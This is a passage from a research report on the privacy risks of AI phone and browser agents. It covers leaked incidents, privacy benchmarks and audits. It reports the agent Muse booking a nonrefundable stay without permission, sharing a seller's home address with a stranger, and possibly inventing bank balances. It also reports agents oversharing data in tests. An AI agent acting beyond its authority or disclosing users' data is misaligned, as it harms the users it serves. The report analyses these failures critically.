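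Muse's separate virtual machines should make accidental mixing less likely, but faults are still possible. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people for finding security problems. Exploiting the flaw would have required a deliberate attack, and there is no evidence that it caused the strange messages. It also would not have been a way for Meta to collect data, since the machine was already in Meta's data center.

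If Muse invented the balances, they aren't evidence that it read anyone's bank account. They are still harmful, because a user who has seen several false messages may dismiss a true one. The employee who got the Signal reminder had a real message from her sister, and Reuters found a working way to access such messages. The fisherman's post had no similar evidence, either of real underlying data or of a way to access it.

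One employee also said Muse had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission. This complaint is about an unauthorized action, so it provides little evidence about what data reached Meta.

### Human callers in a test before launch

In mid-September, Meta expanded a feature that lets Muse phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut or check whether a shop has something in stock. Around the same time, it told employees in internal posts that Muse could pass requests to a "trained human agent", who would place the call. Meta described this version as a confidential product that had not launched. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) and Reuters both reported on the posts on September 22.

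TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) reports that the test covered half of Meta's employees, who could opt out. The contractors needed the details of the request to make the call, and the user received a transcript and a summary afterward. The user had typed the information to Muse, so it reached the contractors without any phone permission.

Some testers learned only afterward that a person had made the call. One employee wrote that a tester had shared information "with the assumption that it is the secure AI" making the call. Koebler gave the example of a sensitive doctor's appointment, which someone might describe more freely to software than to a stranger in a call center.

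Meta told employees that the contractors had received extensive training to keep data safe. An employee objected that training isn't a security mechanism. The employee was right, because a trained contractor can still remember or write down what they read. But it is reasonable to involve people in calls that the AI can't complete, and the company has done something similar before. Siegler (2026), in *Meta Muse is People*, recalled that Facebook's first virtual assistant, M, combined software and people more than a decade ago.

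The posts show that Meta tested this arrangement on employees, but not that contractors handled calls for members of the public. Koebler couldn't determine how often calls in the test went to a person. If Meta introduced the feature with a clear notice before each call, people would be much less surprised, but the same contractors would still receive the same data.

### A home address sent to a buyer

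In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, asked Muse to sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer and sent him Robb's home address for the pickup. The buyer, a stranger to Robb, arrived late at night within a day of the request, and Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Grantham-Philips reported that Robb did not know Muse had accepted the offer, shared his address or sent the message.

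Robb later learned that Muse could send the address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first let it use his Marketplace profile, where he had entered his pickup address. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address, and he warned that other people could misunderstand the setting too.

The harm came from Muse disclosing Robb's address to a third party. Meta gained nothing new, because it owns Marketplace and already had the address. Muse could have sent the same message even if Meta couldn't read the data it handled.

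Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why Robb could object even though he had provided the address for pickups. He expected to give it to a buyer he had approved, at a time they had agreed on. Muse sent the address for its intended purpose, but not under the conditions that made sharing it safe.

Muse also seemed to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item. That broke an instruction, whereas his overly broad permission had allowed it to share the address. Meta acknowledged the pricing error to the Associated Press without further comment and contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps but said he might reconnect them once the agents improve.

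It is unclear how often this happens to other sellers, but the basic facts are less disputed than in Aten's case because the buyer turned up and Robb identified the setting that caused it.

### Phia's copies of web pages

The clearest evidence of unexpected data collection comes from desktop computers rather than phones. The shopping agent Phia compares prices while people browse the web. Its desktop browser extension, a small program added to the browser, collected far more than shopping data, according to Nolan (2025) in *Phia, a popular AI shopping agent founded by Bill Gates’ daughter*.

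Maahir Sharma, a software engineer in Dublin who used to work at Meta, first tested the extension on Amazon. It sent details of product pages to Phia's servers, which he more or less expected. But he saw similar traffic when he opened Gmail, although he hadn't used Phia there. The extension was recording the address of every page he visited and sending Phia the page's complete HTML, the code that contains its text and layout. When Sharma tested it with an account at Revolut, an online bank, the extension logged that activity too.

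Three independent researchers reproduced the findings. Phia was easier to investigate than Muse because a browser extension runs on the user's own computer, where researchers can read its code and watch what it sends. In Phia's code, the three researchers found a function named "logCompleteHTMLtoGCS". GCS is a common abbreviation for Google Cloud Storage, a file storage service.

Phia removed the function after Sharma contacted the company, but it didn't tell users what had happened. A spokesperson told Nolan that Phia had checked page contents to recognize shopping sites and discover new ones. The company said it had done this anonymously and had never stored the data. The function's name casts some doubt on that claim but doesn't prove what happened on the server. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, noted that removing the feature didn't show whether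 Phia had deleted any data it already had.

Users had approved a Chrome prompt that allowed the extension to "read and change all your data on all websites", and Phia cited this as evidence of consent. The prompt described what the extension could do, but Phia's privacy policy wrongly said that it collected limited technical data from retail sites. A user who read the policy carefully would therefore have been less likely to expect the extension to copy their email.

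Phia continued to collect page addresses, which can contain search terms or customer numbers. The security company LayerX found that the extension skipped Google searches but recorded searches on Microsoft's Bing. Nick Nikiforakis, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, noted that people sign in to Phia with a Google or Apple account. Phia could therefore connect a browsing history to a real person, which undermines its description of the data as anonymous. Phia replied that it used each address for a check and discarded it immediately.

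Phia's extension had much broader access than its task needed, as phone agents often do. The evidence came from directly examining that one startup's software, so it doesn't show that Muse or Gemini secretly uploads every screen.

### What the cases establish together

The table applies the four tests for a flow of data to each case. "Not shown" means that no reported evidence answers the question.

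| Case | Did data leave the user's control? | Could the operator read it? | Did the operator use it beyond the task? | Did the user expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao bank balances | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No, judging by the reaction |
| Aten's messages | Yes, if Muse read them | Yes, if Muse read them | Not shown | No |
| Signal reminder | Almost certainly | Yes, if it reached Meta's servers | Not shown | No |
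| Unfamiliar balances | Unknown; probably invented | Unknown | Not shown | No |
| Human callers | Yes | Yes, and contractors handled it | Not shown | Not by some testers |
| Robb's address | Yes; a stranger received it | Meta already had it | Not shown | He expected to be asked first |
| Phia's page copies | Yes | Yes | Yes, to find new shopping sites | Not on pages unrelated to shopping |

The better-supported explanation for these incidents is that broad permissions allowed more than people realized. Nobody has shown that Muse defeated an operating system's protections in any of them. Muse could still read an app's messages through Android notifications or a Mac's screen after the user declined to connect that app in Muse's settings. The same request failed on the iPhone, where the operating system blocked the other routes.

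Phia is the only company in the table for which there is good evidence that it used data for more than the task, and its software was also the easiest to inspect. The cases don't establish that Meta used Muse data for advertising or built Muse to collect messages.

These reports also can't show how common the problems are. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, and Paul reviewed a few dozen posts, largely from a group that exists to collect complaints. Some employees also had test versions, so dividing the number of posts by the number of downloads would not give a failure rate. Reporters had more reason to look for problems at Meta, given its history and Muse's popularity, so the lack of similar stories about OpenAI's dots doesn't mean that dots are safer.

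Reported incidents can also understate data collection. The employee learned that Muse had read her sister's message only because it reminded her to reply. Without the reminder, she would have had nothing to report. Anecdotes therefore overrepresent agents that mention what they have read, and could miss a much larger flow of data that never produces a strange notification.

The employees whose posts leaked were writing to colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate for the public, but they were often guessing at the cause, as outside users do. A log of which tool Muse used, what text the tool returned and which account that text came from would settle most of these disputes. Meta is in the best position to produce one, and in a case like Aten's it could do so with the user's consent, without exposing anyone else's messages.

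## What have independent tests measured?

In a controlled test, researchers create the phone's contents and know which data each task requires. They can therefore count any extra data an agent takes or gives away, without relying on what users remember from a setup screen.

These tests examine whether an agent discloses more than its task needs, for example by entering a date of birth in an optional box. They also examine what the agent's software sends to the operator. An agent that leaves every optional box empty could still upload a picture of each screen, so the way an agent fills out forms doesn't show how much data the operator collects.

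### Ten imitation apps

*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, April 2026) introduced MyPhoneBench, a test of how agents handle personal data during ordinary errands. Commercial apps don't show researchers what an agent typed into a box and then deleted, so the team built ten Android apps that imitate services such as DoorDash, Booking.com and Zocdoc, a site for finding doctors. Each app logs every edit to a form, even if the agent never submits the form.

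The agent works for a fictional user whose data falls into two classes. It may freely use items such as a name or a food preference, but it must request approval before reading others, such as a phone number. The simulated user always approves, so the test isolates the agent's own restraint but can't show what an agent does after a refusal.

Three probes check for unnecessary use of data. The first counts permission requests that the task doesn't need. For example, a form might have a required field for the user's insurer and an optional field for an insurance ID, which the agent needs approval to use. The second checks for repeated disclosure. A form might include a box labeled "Priority Scheduling" for a phone number that the agent has already entered elsewhere. The third counts optional personal fields that the agent fills in, such as a date of birth placed between two required fields.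 The agent has the date and needs no approval to use it, so it only has to leave the box blank.

Each probe produces a score from 0 to 1, and the privacy score is the average score across the probes the agent reached. This average alone could mislead, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the forms where it might disclose too much. Tang and colleagues therefore also calculate a privacy-qualified success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completed with a privacy score of at least 0.7.

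A task can count as privacy-qualified even if the agent discloses some data unnecessarily. Suppose Priya asks an agent to book a dentist, and the app contains two boxes that ask again for her phone number. The agent requests only the permissions it needs, so it scores 1 on the first probe. It enters her number in one of the two boxes, which is on a marketing form, and scores 0.5 on the second. It also fills in an optional date of birth, so it scores 0.5 on the third if the penalty for that is half a point. The average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.67, so the booking counts as a success but not as a privacy-qualified one. If the agent had left the date of birth blank, the average would have been about 0.83 and the task would have qualified, even though the agent still entered Priya's number on the marketing form.

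The team ran five models on 300 tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how many of each model's completed tasks fell below the privacy threshold.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average privacy score | Completed with adequate privacy | Completed tasks below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 68.4% | 47.2% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 73.8% | 47.6% | 37% |
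| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 77.3% | 45.2% | 31% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 71.0% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 60.5% | 22.0% | 56% |

Claude completed the most tasks, but Qwen completed slightly more with adequate privacy. Qwen's lead was probably one task, 119 to 118, because the percentages match whole numbers out of the 250 single-session tasks. For all five models, the gap between tasks completed and tasks completed with adequate privacy was much larger than that.

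Every model had the most trouble with optional fields. In the app that imitates a motor vehicle office, the average score on that probe was 41%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward completing things, since the agent didn't have to see through a trick or work out a permission rule. Operators could reduce the problem by telling agents to leave optional fields blank, but some of those fields are useful. Priya would want a restaurant to know about her shellfish allergy even if the booking form didn't require it. An agent in real use has to judge which fields are unnecessary, a decision the researchers made in advance for their test.

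The remaining 50 tasks tested memory in two parts. An agent could save a preference in one session and needed it in a later one. Gemini 3 Pro saved a useful preference in 73% of the tasks designed to prompt saving, but used one correctly in only 20% of the later sessions. A user in that position has more personal data stored but gets little benefit from it. Claude's figures were 87% and 72%.

### What MyPhoneBench leaves out

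Most disclosures in MyPhoneBench go to the app maker rather than the operator. When an agent types a date of birth into a dentist's form, the dentist's company learns it. The permission probe is more relevant to the operator, because an approved phone number enters the model's context and reaches the operator's server if the model runs there. The same server receives a screenshot at every step, which the privacy score doesn't count. Tang and colleagues list data sent over the network among the risks they didn't cover.

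The researchers also ran the models in their own software, without the approval prompts and other safeguards of a commercial product. Gemini 3 Pro's 22% therefore doesn't measure the Gemini agent on a Pixel phone, and the test didn't include Muse or dots. Some of the researchers work on Tencent's AI models, which compete with the ones tested. The team published the apps, the code and the record of each run, so others can check the results.

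Newer models have since replaced these five. They may disclose less, but being better at tasks won't necessarily make them do so. Because Claude was good at finishing tasks, it reached more of the forms where it then disclosed too much.

### Can agents recognize private content?

An earlier test, SAPA-Bench, examined whether a model notices that something is private. Lin, Li and colleagues published it in August 2025 in *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents*. The test contains 7,138 scenarios from 50 popular apps. Each scenario combines one screenshot with an instruction, such as pasting an email address into a web form. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the screenshots from a pool of about 80,000 and drafted the labels, which seven students then checked.

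The test covered seven models, two built to operate phones and five general-purpose. Each model had to detect whether a scenario involved private information, identify whether that information was in the screenshot or the instruction, rate its sensitivity and assign it to one of eight categories. Each also had to respond with a warning to the user.

GPT-4o flagged 80% of the scenarios as private, while the two phone models flagged about a third. Most models did better on highly sensitive content. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized 91% of the most sensitive scenarios but only 56% of the least sensitive ones, such as browsing history.

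Without a hint about privacy, Gemini gave an adequate warning in 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 16%. With an explicit hint, Gemini reached 67%, the best result for warnings. The rates without a hint are closer to ordinary use, since few people remind an agent to think about privacy before each request. Putting the hint in the agent's standing instructions might be an easy way for an operator to improve them.

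One weakness of SAPA-Bench as a measure of judgment is that all its scenarios involve private information, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect recognition score. One model, LLaVA-NeXT, flagged about 80% of scenarios at every level of sensitivity, which may reflect a general tendency to answer yes. The test also requires a warning when a user has directly asked the agent to log in with a password. Many people would find that warning pointless, and they might stop reading warnings altogether after seeing enough of them.

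When the model runs in a data center, recognizing sensitive information also doesn't keep it from the operator, who receives the screenshot before the model can assess it. A warning can still stop the agent from passing the information to someone else.

### What an operator could learn from the screenshots

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) deals more directly with the operator by testing what a company could learn about a person from the screenshots an agent sends while doing its job. The researchers invented 50 people and placed details of their lives in recordings of an agent using 16 Android apps. The 320 recordings average about 11 screenshots each and contain 2,960 private details in total, including names, health conditions, incomes and shopping habits.

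The researchers then gave the screenshots to five models and asked them to find the private details and build a profile of the user. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, found either 75% or 83% of the details, as the paper reports both figures. It got about 70% of the profile right, and was more accurate on facts shown openly, such as a phone number (83%), than on those it had to infer, such as a lifestyle (59%). A smaller check with iPhone screenshots produced similar results, with 65% of the profile correct.

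GPT-5-mini is a small, inexpensive model, so an operator wouldn't need unusual resources to do this. The agents in the recordings were doing ordinary tasks, and nobody had attacked them. But the study measures what an operator could infer, and provides no evidence that any operator does so. The people were also fictional, and real lives may be less consistent and harder to piece together.

Cen and colleagues also tested a defense in which a second model examines each screenshot before it goes to the cloud and blurs anything private but irrelevant to the task. The blurring reduced GPT-5-mini's profile accuracy from about 70% to 47%, but the agents chose the expected next action 6% to 10% less often.

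The paper's summary is more favorable, pairing a reduction in profiling of up to 58% with a performance loss of about 8%, but those figures come from different versions of the defense. The version that reduced profiling by up to 58% also blurred private details the task needed, and it lowered the agents' performance by 15% to 20%. The version with the loss of about 8% reduced profiling by at most 47%.

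A small loss of accuracy at each step can compound over a task. One agent chose the right action 91.5% of the time on the original screenshots and 83.4% on the blurred ones. If any mistake ended the task and each step were independent, the agent would finish an 11-step task 38% of the time without the blurring defense and 14% with it. Agents can often recover from a wrong tap, so the real difference should be smaller.

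The blurring model would also have to run on the phone, since sending the screenshot to a server for blurring would expose the information the blurring is meant to hide. Cen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 4 gigabytes, a third of the memory of a 12-gigabyte phone.

For *CAPED* (2026), another test of screenshots, researchers planted private facts and labeled each one according to whether the task requires it. An AI judge lists the private facts visible in a whole series of screenshots, then matches its list against the planted ones. The labels separate the data an agent had to see from incidental data, such as the therapy appointment in Priya's calendar.

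### Intercepting a phone's traffic

Researchers who use screenshot tests assume that the pictures reach the operator. To find out what an app sends, they have to record its network traffic. Because apps encrypt most of what they send, a simple recording shows only which servers an app contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged with them.

To read the contents of encrypted messages, a researcher places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the phone and the internet. The phone has to trust a certificate that the researcher installs. The proxy can then decrypt each message, save a copy, encrypt it again and send it on.

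Many phone apps resist this through certificate pinning, accepting only certificates their developer has chosen. Researchers can modify an app to remove the check, but the modified app may be unstable, according to *mopri* (2026), which describes a set of tools for analyzing apps. A recording can also include traffic from other apps and the operating system.

These obstacles have limited studies of simpler AI apps. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined 20 mental health apps and decrypted the traffic of 8. For the other 12, the researchers could see only which servers the apps contacted. They also typed a canary phrase, distinctive text they could search for later, into apps that offered a chatbot or similar service. In all five apps where they could both enter the phrase and read the traffic, the phrase went to the app maker's servers.

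*On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) describes similar trouble. Three of its 16 apps wouldn't run in the test environment, and seven others crashed frequently. The researchers still found apps sending user and device identifiers. The connections were encrypted, which protected the identifiers from eavesdroppers but not from the companies receiving them.

The most relevant phone study, *AppleStorm* (Magid, August 2025), concerns the older Siri. It reported that Siri sent dictated WhatsApp and iMessage texts to Apple's servers even when the task didn't require it. Those servers were outside Private Cloud Compute, so that system's guarantees didn't apply to the texts. Siri also sent information about which apps were installed and active, and the names of audio recordings being played. Magid's slides name two groups of Apple servers, one that received message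 data and information about active apps, and one that received location and lists of apps by topic.

Magid works for Lumia Security, an Israeli company that benefits from attention to such risks. According to CyberScoop (2025), Lumia concluded that Apple collected more data than its privacy policies indicated. Lumia first reported its findings to Apple in February 2025, and Apple acknowledged them in March. Apple has since rebuilt Siri with more powerful models, including Google's, as *The future of Siri* describes, so the findings may not apply to Siri AI. They still show why a test has to cover all of an assistant's traffic, since inspecting Private Cloud Compute would not have revealed messages sent elsewhere.

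No published study appears to have intercepted the traffic of Muse, dots, Siri AI or Gemini's app automation. For Muse and dots, a recording of the phone's traffic would contain the user's conversation with the agent and anything the app uploads from the device. Connectors bypass the phone, so the recording would miss what the agent reads through them, such as an inbox.

Interception could still show whether Muse uploads notifications without being asked, which the Signal reminder left open. Researchers could give Muse notification access on a test phone, send the phone a Signal message containing a canary phrase, and watch the traffic without asking Muse to do anything. If the phrase appeared in the traffic, that would show Muse had uploaded the notification. Repeating the test with many messages could show whether it uploads all of them or only some. If certificate pinning prevented researchers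 from reading the traffic, a burst of data after each notification would suggest uploads but not prove them.

### The audit of browser assistants

For now, the closest evidence comes from browser assistants, which are extensions that add an AI model to a web browser to answer questions about a page, summarize it and sometimes fill in forms. Like a phone agent, a browser assistant reads what is on the user's screen and usually sends it to a server. Researchers can intercept this traffic because the assistant, unlike Muse, reads the screen on the user's own computer.

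Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten popular Chrome extensions in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, though the final version, published that August, covers nine. They routed the browser's traffic through a proxy and visited 20 websites with each extension. Ten were public sites, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten were private spaces that the researchers logged in to with their own accounts, including a health portal, Gmail and a US tax site. On each site they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then answer a question about it.

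Nine of the ten extensions sent requests to their makers' own servers to produce an answer. Harpa collected the full contents of the page on all 20 sites, although its Chrome store listing said "we do not collect or sell userdata". Merlin also collected what the researchers typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax site.

Some assistants sent data to companies other than their operators. Merlin passed users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, a similar service. Someone asking for a summary has reason to expect that the assistant's maker will receive the page, but not that an analytics company will learn about it.

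The extensions mostly sent data when someone used them, though two ran automatically whenever the user made a web search. They didn't record the researchers' scrolling and clicking in the background. Phia's extension collected data more broadly, copying pages where the user hadn't asked for anything.

The audit also found that designs varied. Perplexity's extension sent only a page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. The server couldn't log in as the user, so it never received private pages. Wiseone asked for consent on each new site. Perplexity's method works well for summarizing news, but an agent can't use it to answer an email or change a booking, because those tasks require access to the user's account. Asking for consent on each site would suit agents better, but it would interrupt users more often.

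The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles. They posed as a rich man from Southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses, and revealed these facts through web searches. Four assistants then correctly answered questions about all five traits and suggested activities involving horses, even in a new browser tab.

This evidence is weaker than the recorded traffic. Two of the four, Sider and Monica, also answered yes to some of the questions when the researchers hadn't revealed anything, so some correct answers may have been guesses. A personalized answer also doesn't prove that a company keeps a profile on its servers, because the answer may draw on chat history stored in the browser. Harpa and another extension, Copilot, stored the history there and sent all of it with each new question.

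The first version of the study mentions no replies or fixes from the companies. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), by another team, reports 30 privacy vulnerabilities across eight agents that can operate a browser, with at least one in each agent. The team notified everyone affected. The best-documented fix is still Phia's removal of its page-copying function. Companies can update an extension at any time, so these audits apply only to the versions tested.

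### Why traffic can't show what happens on a server

A recording of a phone's traffic doesn't show what happens to data after it reaches the operator's server. Suppose researchers see a screenshot of Priya's calendar arrive at a data center. The operator might delete it within a second, keep it for 30 days, show it to a contractor or add it to a training set. The traffic from her phone would look the same in each case. The operator could also send the data from its server to another company, and a recording made on the phone would not include that transfer.

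Users can't tell from their accounts alone what data a company has kept. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that a platform may keep chat logs that users can't see. Vekaria and colleagues deleted each assistant's history before starting a new test but couldn't confirm that the company had deleted its copy.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that an operator has used data by looking for the effects. They can compare the ads shown to matched accounts, or plant a unique phrase and later check whether a new model can complete it. Completing a long random phrase would be strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce one by chance. A negative result on either test would prove much less, because models don't memorize most text that appears only once in their training data, and an operator could use data in ways that never affect an ad or an answer.

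### What access an auditor would need

An auditor can follow data past that point only with access to the operator's systems. The safest way to start is with test accounts containing invented messages, calendars and contacts, each with its own canary phrases. The auditor can then search for those phrases without reading any real person's mail.

The operator would have to provide the log of what the agent read in each test, including the text that each tool returned. The auditor would also need to search everywhere a copy might end up, such as the agent's memory, error reports, safety reviews, backups, training data and the systems that choose ads. Since the operator could overlook a storage system or leave it out, the auditor should also be able to examine the server software to see where it sends data.

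The auditor could also use records of employee access to check whether a contractor opened a test conversation, provided that staff can't alter those records. To check deletion, the auditor would delete some of the planted data as an ordinary user would, wait until the operator's stated deadline has passed, and search for it again.

The operator shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could treat them differently. That is hard to arrange when the operator's staff have to help with the searches. The auditor could open the accounts anonymously, use them for several months and reveal them only when the search begins. The auditor would also need to repeat the work after major updates and be free to publish the results even if the operator objects.

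## Do users understand what they have agreed to?

Few users will see an auditor's findings about their agent. They learn what it collects from its store page, its privacy policy, its setup screens, the permission requests that appear while it works and, in some products, a record of what it did. Most of these disclosures, like app permissions, suit apps with a fixed purpose. When Priya installs a phone agent, neither she nor the operator knows that it will search her messages three weeks later to find out what Sam eats.

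At setup, the operator can therefore explain what the agent will be able to reach and what the operator may do with the data, but not which data the agent will read. A request during a task can be much more specific, but it interrupts Priya when she wants the task finished.

### The store page and the privacy label

Priya first sees the agent's store page, where the description and pictures show tasks the agent can do but give little information about the data each task uses. Further down is a privacy label, a standard summary of the kinds of data an app collects. Apple introduced these labels in 2020, and Google added a similar Data Safety section to its Play store in 2022.

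Apple's label lists types of data, such as contacts, precise location, and emails or text messages, and shows whether the company links each type to the user's identity or uses it to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Developers provide this information themselves. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* requires it for every new app or update submitted, and it must cover any outside company's code in the app. Apple can act against a developer whose label is false, but it doesn't base the label on measurements of what the app sends.

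Some data doesn't have to appear on a privacy label. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* lists several exemptions, including information that only Apple collects and data from some health research. Apple's definition of collection also excludes data that a server uses to answer a request and then doesn't keep. If an operator's model processed a screenshot of Priya's calendar to answer a request and the operator then deleted it, the screenshot wouldn't have to be listed on the label, even though it had left her phone.

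### Muse's 31 data types

*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported that Muse declares that it collects 31 types of data. The count came from Surfshark, which sells virtual private networks and other privacy products, so it benefits when people worry about data collection. But anyone can check the count, because Surfshark bases its rankings mainly on the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, as 9to5Mac's *AI chatbot privacy ratings for the most popular iPhone apps* explains.

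Surfshark counts 35 types of data. In April, it found that the ten most popular chatbot apps declared an average of 14, according to Thairath Online's *Survey Reveals Top 10 AI Apps* (2026). Its study of 171 apps from large technology companies found that Meta's apps averaged 25, the most of any company, according to Lahiri's *Meta collects three times more user data than Microsoft or Apple* (2026). Muse's total is more than double the chatbot average but only six above Meta's.

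Ofonagoro's headline ranked Muse second, while TechRadar's *Meta Muse has already broken a record* reported that it beat all competitors. Both could be right if the only app ranked above Muse was Meta's own Meta AI, which came first in April.

The count measures how many kinds of data Meta has declared, not how much of each it collects or what it does with the data. The same "emails or text messages" declaration could cover an app that reads one text message and an app that copies ten years of them. An accurate label for a general-purpose agent should also have a high count, since the agent might handle almost anything. If a rival left half its data types off its label, Surfshark's method would rank it as more private than Muse.

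### How accurate the labels are

Incomplete privacy labels are common. *PrivPRISM* (2026), a study of apps' privacy declarations, cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data Safety section. It also cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, in which 60% declared different practices on the two systems. Some apps do behave differently on the two systems, so not every mismatch is an error, but users can't tell which ones are.

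Many errors may come from confusion. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes research in which developers misunderstood the terms on Apple's form or weren't sure what they had to disclose. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) compared the traffic of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset with their labels. Undeclared data types made up 63% of the violations, most often diagnostic data, usage information and device identifiers. It also found that outright contradictions, where an app collected data that its label said it didn't, came more from other companies' code than from the developers' own.

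None of these studies covered Muse or dots. Muse's label lists all but four data types, so its main limitation is vagueness. Even an accurate label might not help much, because research cited in *Disclosure Divergence* found that users struggle with the terminology and that labels have little effect on how well they manage their privacy.

Researchers can at least follow how privacy labels change. The *Privacy Label Observatory Wiki*, from the GWUSEC group at George Washington University, describes regular snapshots of the labels of more than 1.6 million apps. These snapshots could show whether an operator quietly added a data type to an app's label after launch.

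### What a policy could promise in advance

A privacy policy can explain what a label leaves out, such as why data is collected, who receives it and how long it is stored. But policies for AI products are often vague on these points. In a disclosure for its Meta AI app, which is separate from Muse, Meta says that how much data it links to a person depends on their use of the app, and that it decides how long to keep the data "on a case-by-case basis".

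The first of these is unavoidable, because Meta can't know how much Priya will use an agent, but the second is a choice. Even if an operator can't list in advance the data its agent will read, it can still promise to delete every screenshot within a day, or never to train on messages written by other people.

### What people think an agent collects

No published study appears to have tested how well users of Muse, dots, Siri AI or Gemini's app automation understand those products. The closest evidence comes from small studies of similar tools.

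*PrivWeb* (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate a screen. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared, and one explained that they hadn't examined the policies. Some guessed, without evidence, that companies trained on their data or stored it in the cloud. Participants commonly believed that the agent collected whatever was on the screen, which is roughly how such agents work.

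Some chatbot users have similar suspicions. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers interviewed US women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Sixteen assumed that the companies collected their conversations along with account and technical information, and fifteen believed that a company would probably keep copies of data the women had deleted.

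The people in these studies expected companies to collect a lot of data, but they couldn't say what was collected, where it went or how long it stayed there. Someone with only a general suspicion can refuse to use an agent or accept the risk, but can't easily decide which permission to withhold.

People can also look directly at the data and miss what it reveals. Cen and colleagues ran a user study alongside their screenshot test. Sixteen people read an invented person's profile, viewed screenshots from an agent's work and rated how exposed each kind of information was. Each participant saw one set of original screenshots and one set with private details blurred. On a scale from 1 to 5, average perceived risk was 3.70 for the originals and 2.78 for the blurred set, a large effect (r = 0.68). Thirteen of the 16 rated the overall risk of the original set as high.

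But when participants gave an attribute a low or uncertain rating, the AI models had inferred it correctly in 32% of cases. These were often interests or occupations, which were not stated on any single screen. The participants had been asked to think about privacy and knew the person's profile, so someone glancing at an agent's work on their own phone would probably miss more.

Users' confidence that they understand an AI agent is a poor guide to whether they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software professionals who use AI agents, mainly for coding, and a later survey of 115. Almost half the interviewees said they understood the agent's behavior only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73% believed they understood it fully, yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents had done what they claimed. If professionals are unsure what agents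 do out of sight, Priya is unlikely to learn it from a setup screen.

### Setup screens that mislead, and some that may not

During setup, an operator has the user's full attention, but the user knows least about what she will later ask the agent to do. Operators' design choices at this stage have drawn much of the criticism of phone agents, but the evidence against them varies. A design demonstrably misleads people if it makes them believe something that tests show to be false. Critics may suspect other designs of steering people without having measured any effect.

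Phia's privacy policy was demonstrably misleading, since tests of its extension contradicted it. Muse's list of connectors is close to demonstrably misleading too. It looks like a list of the services Muse can read, so someone who declines a service there could reasonably assume that Muse can't read it. The Signal reminder and the tests that followed showed that Muse could still read the messages through other permissions, which had surprised even some Meta employees. But nobody has tested how many ordinary users misread the list.

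The underlying problem is bundled permission, where one approval covers several things a person might want to decide separately. For example, someone who grants notification access so that an agent can track a parcel also gives it access to messages from their sister. Android displays an accurate warning that the app will be able to read all notifications, including the text of messages. But a user who is thinking about the parcel can understand every word of that warning and still not think of their sister's messages.

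A company can set a default without saying anything false. Meta and OpenAI both disclose that training is on by default, but the default still treats a failure to act as permission. People in the *PrivWeb* interviews who hadn't read the policies would have given that permission without making a decision. A company that wanted to know what its users prefer could ask them during setup, with neither answer preselected.

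Operators also spread controls over several menus, as with deletion in ChatGPT and Gemini's access to notifications. These obstacles are well documented, but they don't prove that a company meant to discourage anyone, because large products often end up with separate menus as different teams add features. Whether Priya can find the setting matters more to her than the company's intent. Researchers could test whether people can find such settings by asking them to turn off an agent's access to messages and recording how many succeed.

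Meta presents Muse as a productivity assistant for adults. Its mascot looks like a plush toy, and TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* quotes AI experts and child-safety campaigners who worry about the "cuddly, disarming design", especially because Meta is planning a keychain companion called Muse Charm.

A friendly character could plausibly make people share more, but no one appears to have tested this for Muse. An experiment could randomly give new users either the mascot or a plain icon and compare the permissions they grant. Without such a test, the mascot is weak evidence of deception, and a false explanation would do more harm than a cute character.

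### What happens when a prompt appears

A runtime prompt, which asks for permission during a task, avoids the main weakness of asking at setup. By then the request is for specific data, such as Priya's messages with Sam, and Priya knows why the agent is requesting it. But prompts usually omit what the operator will keep afterward, and they help only if people read them.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% believed they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. The researchers also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts.

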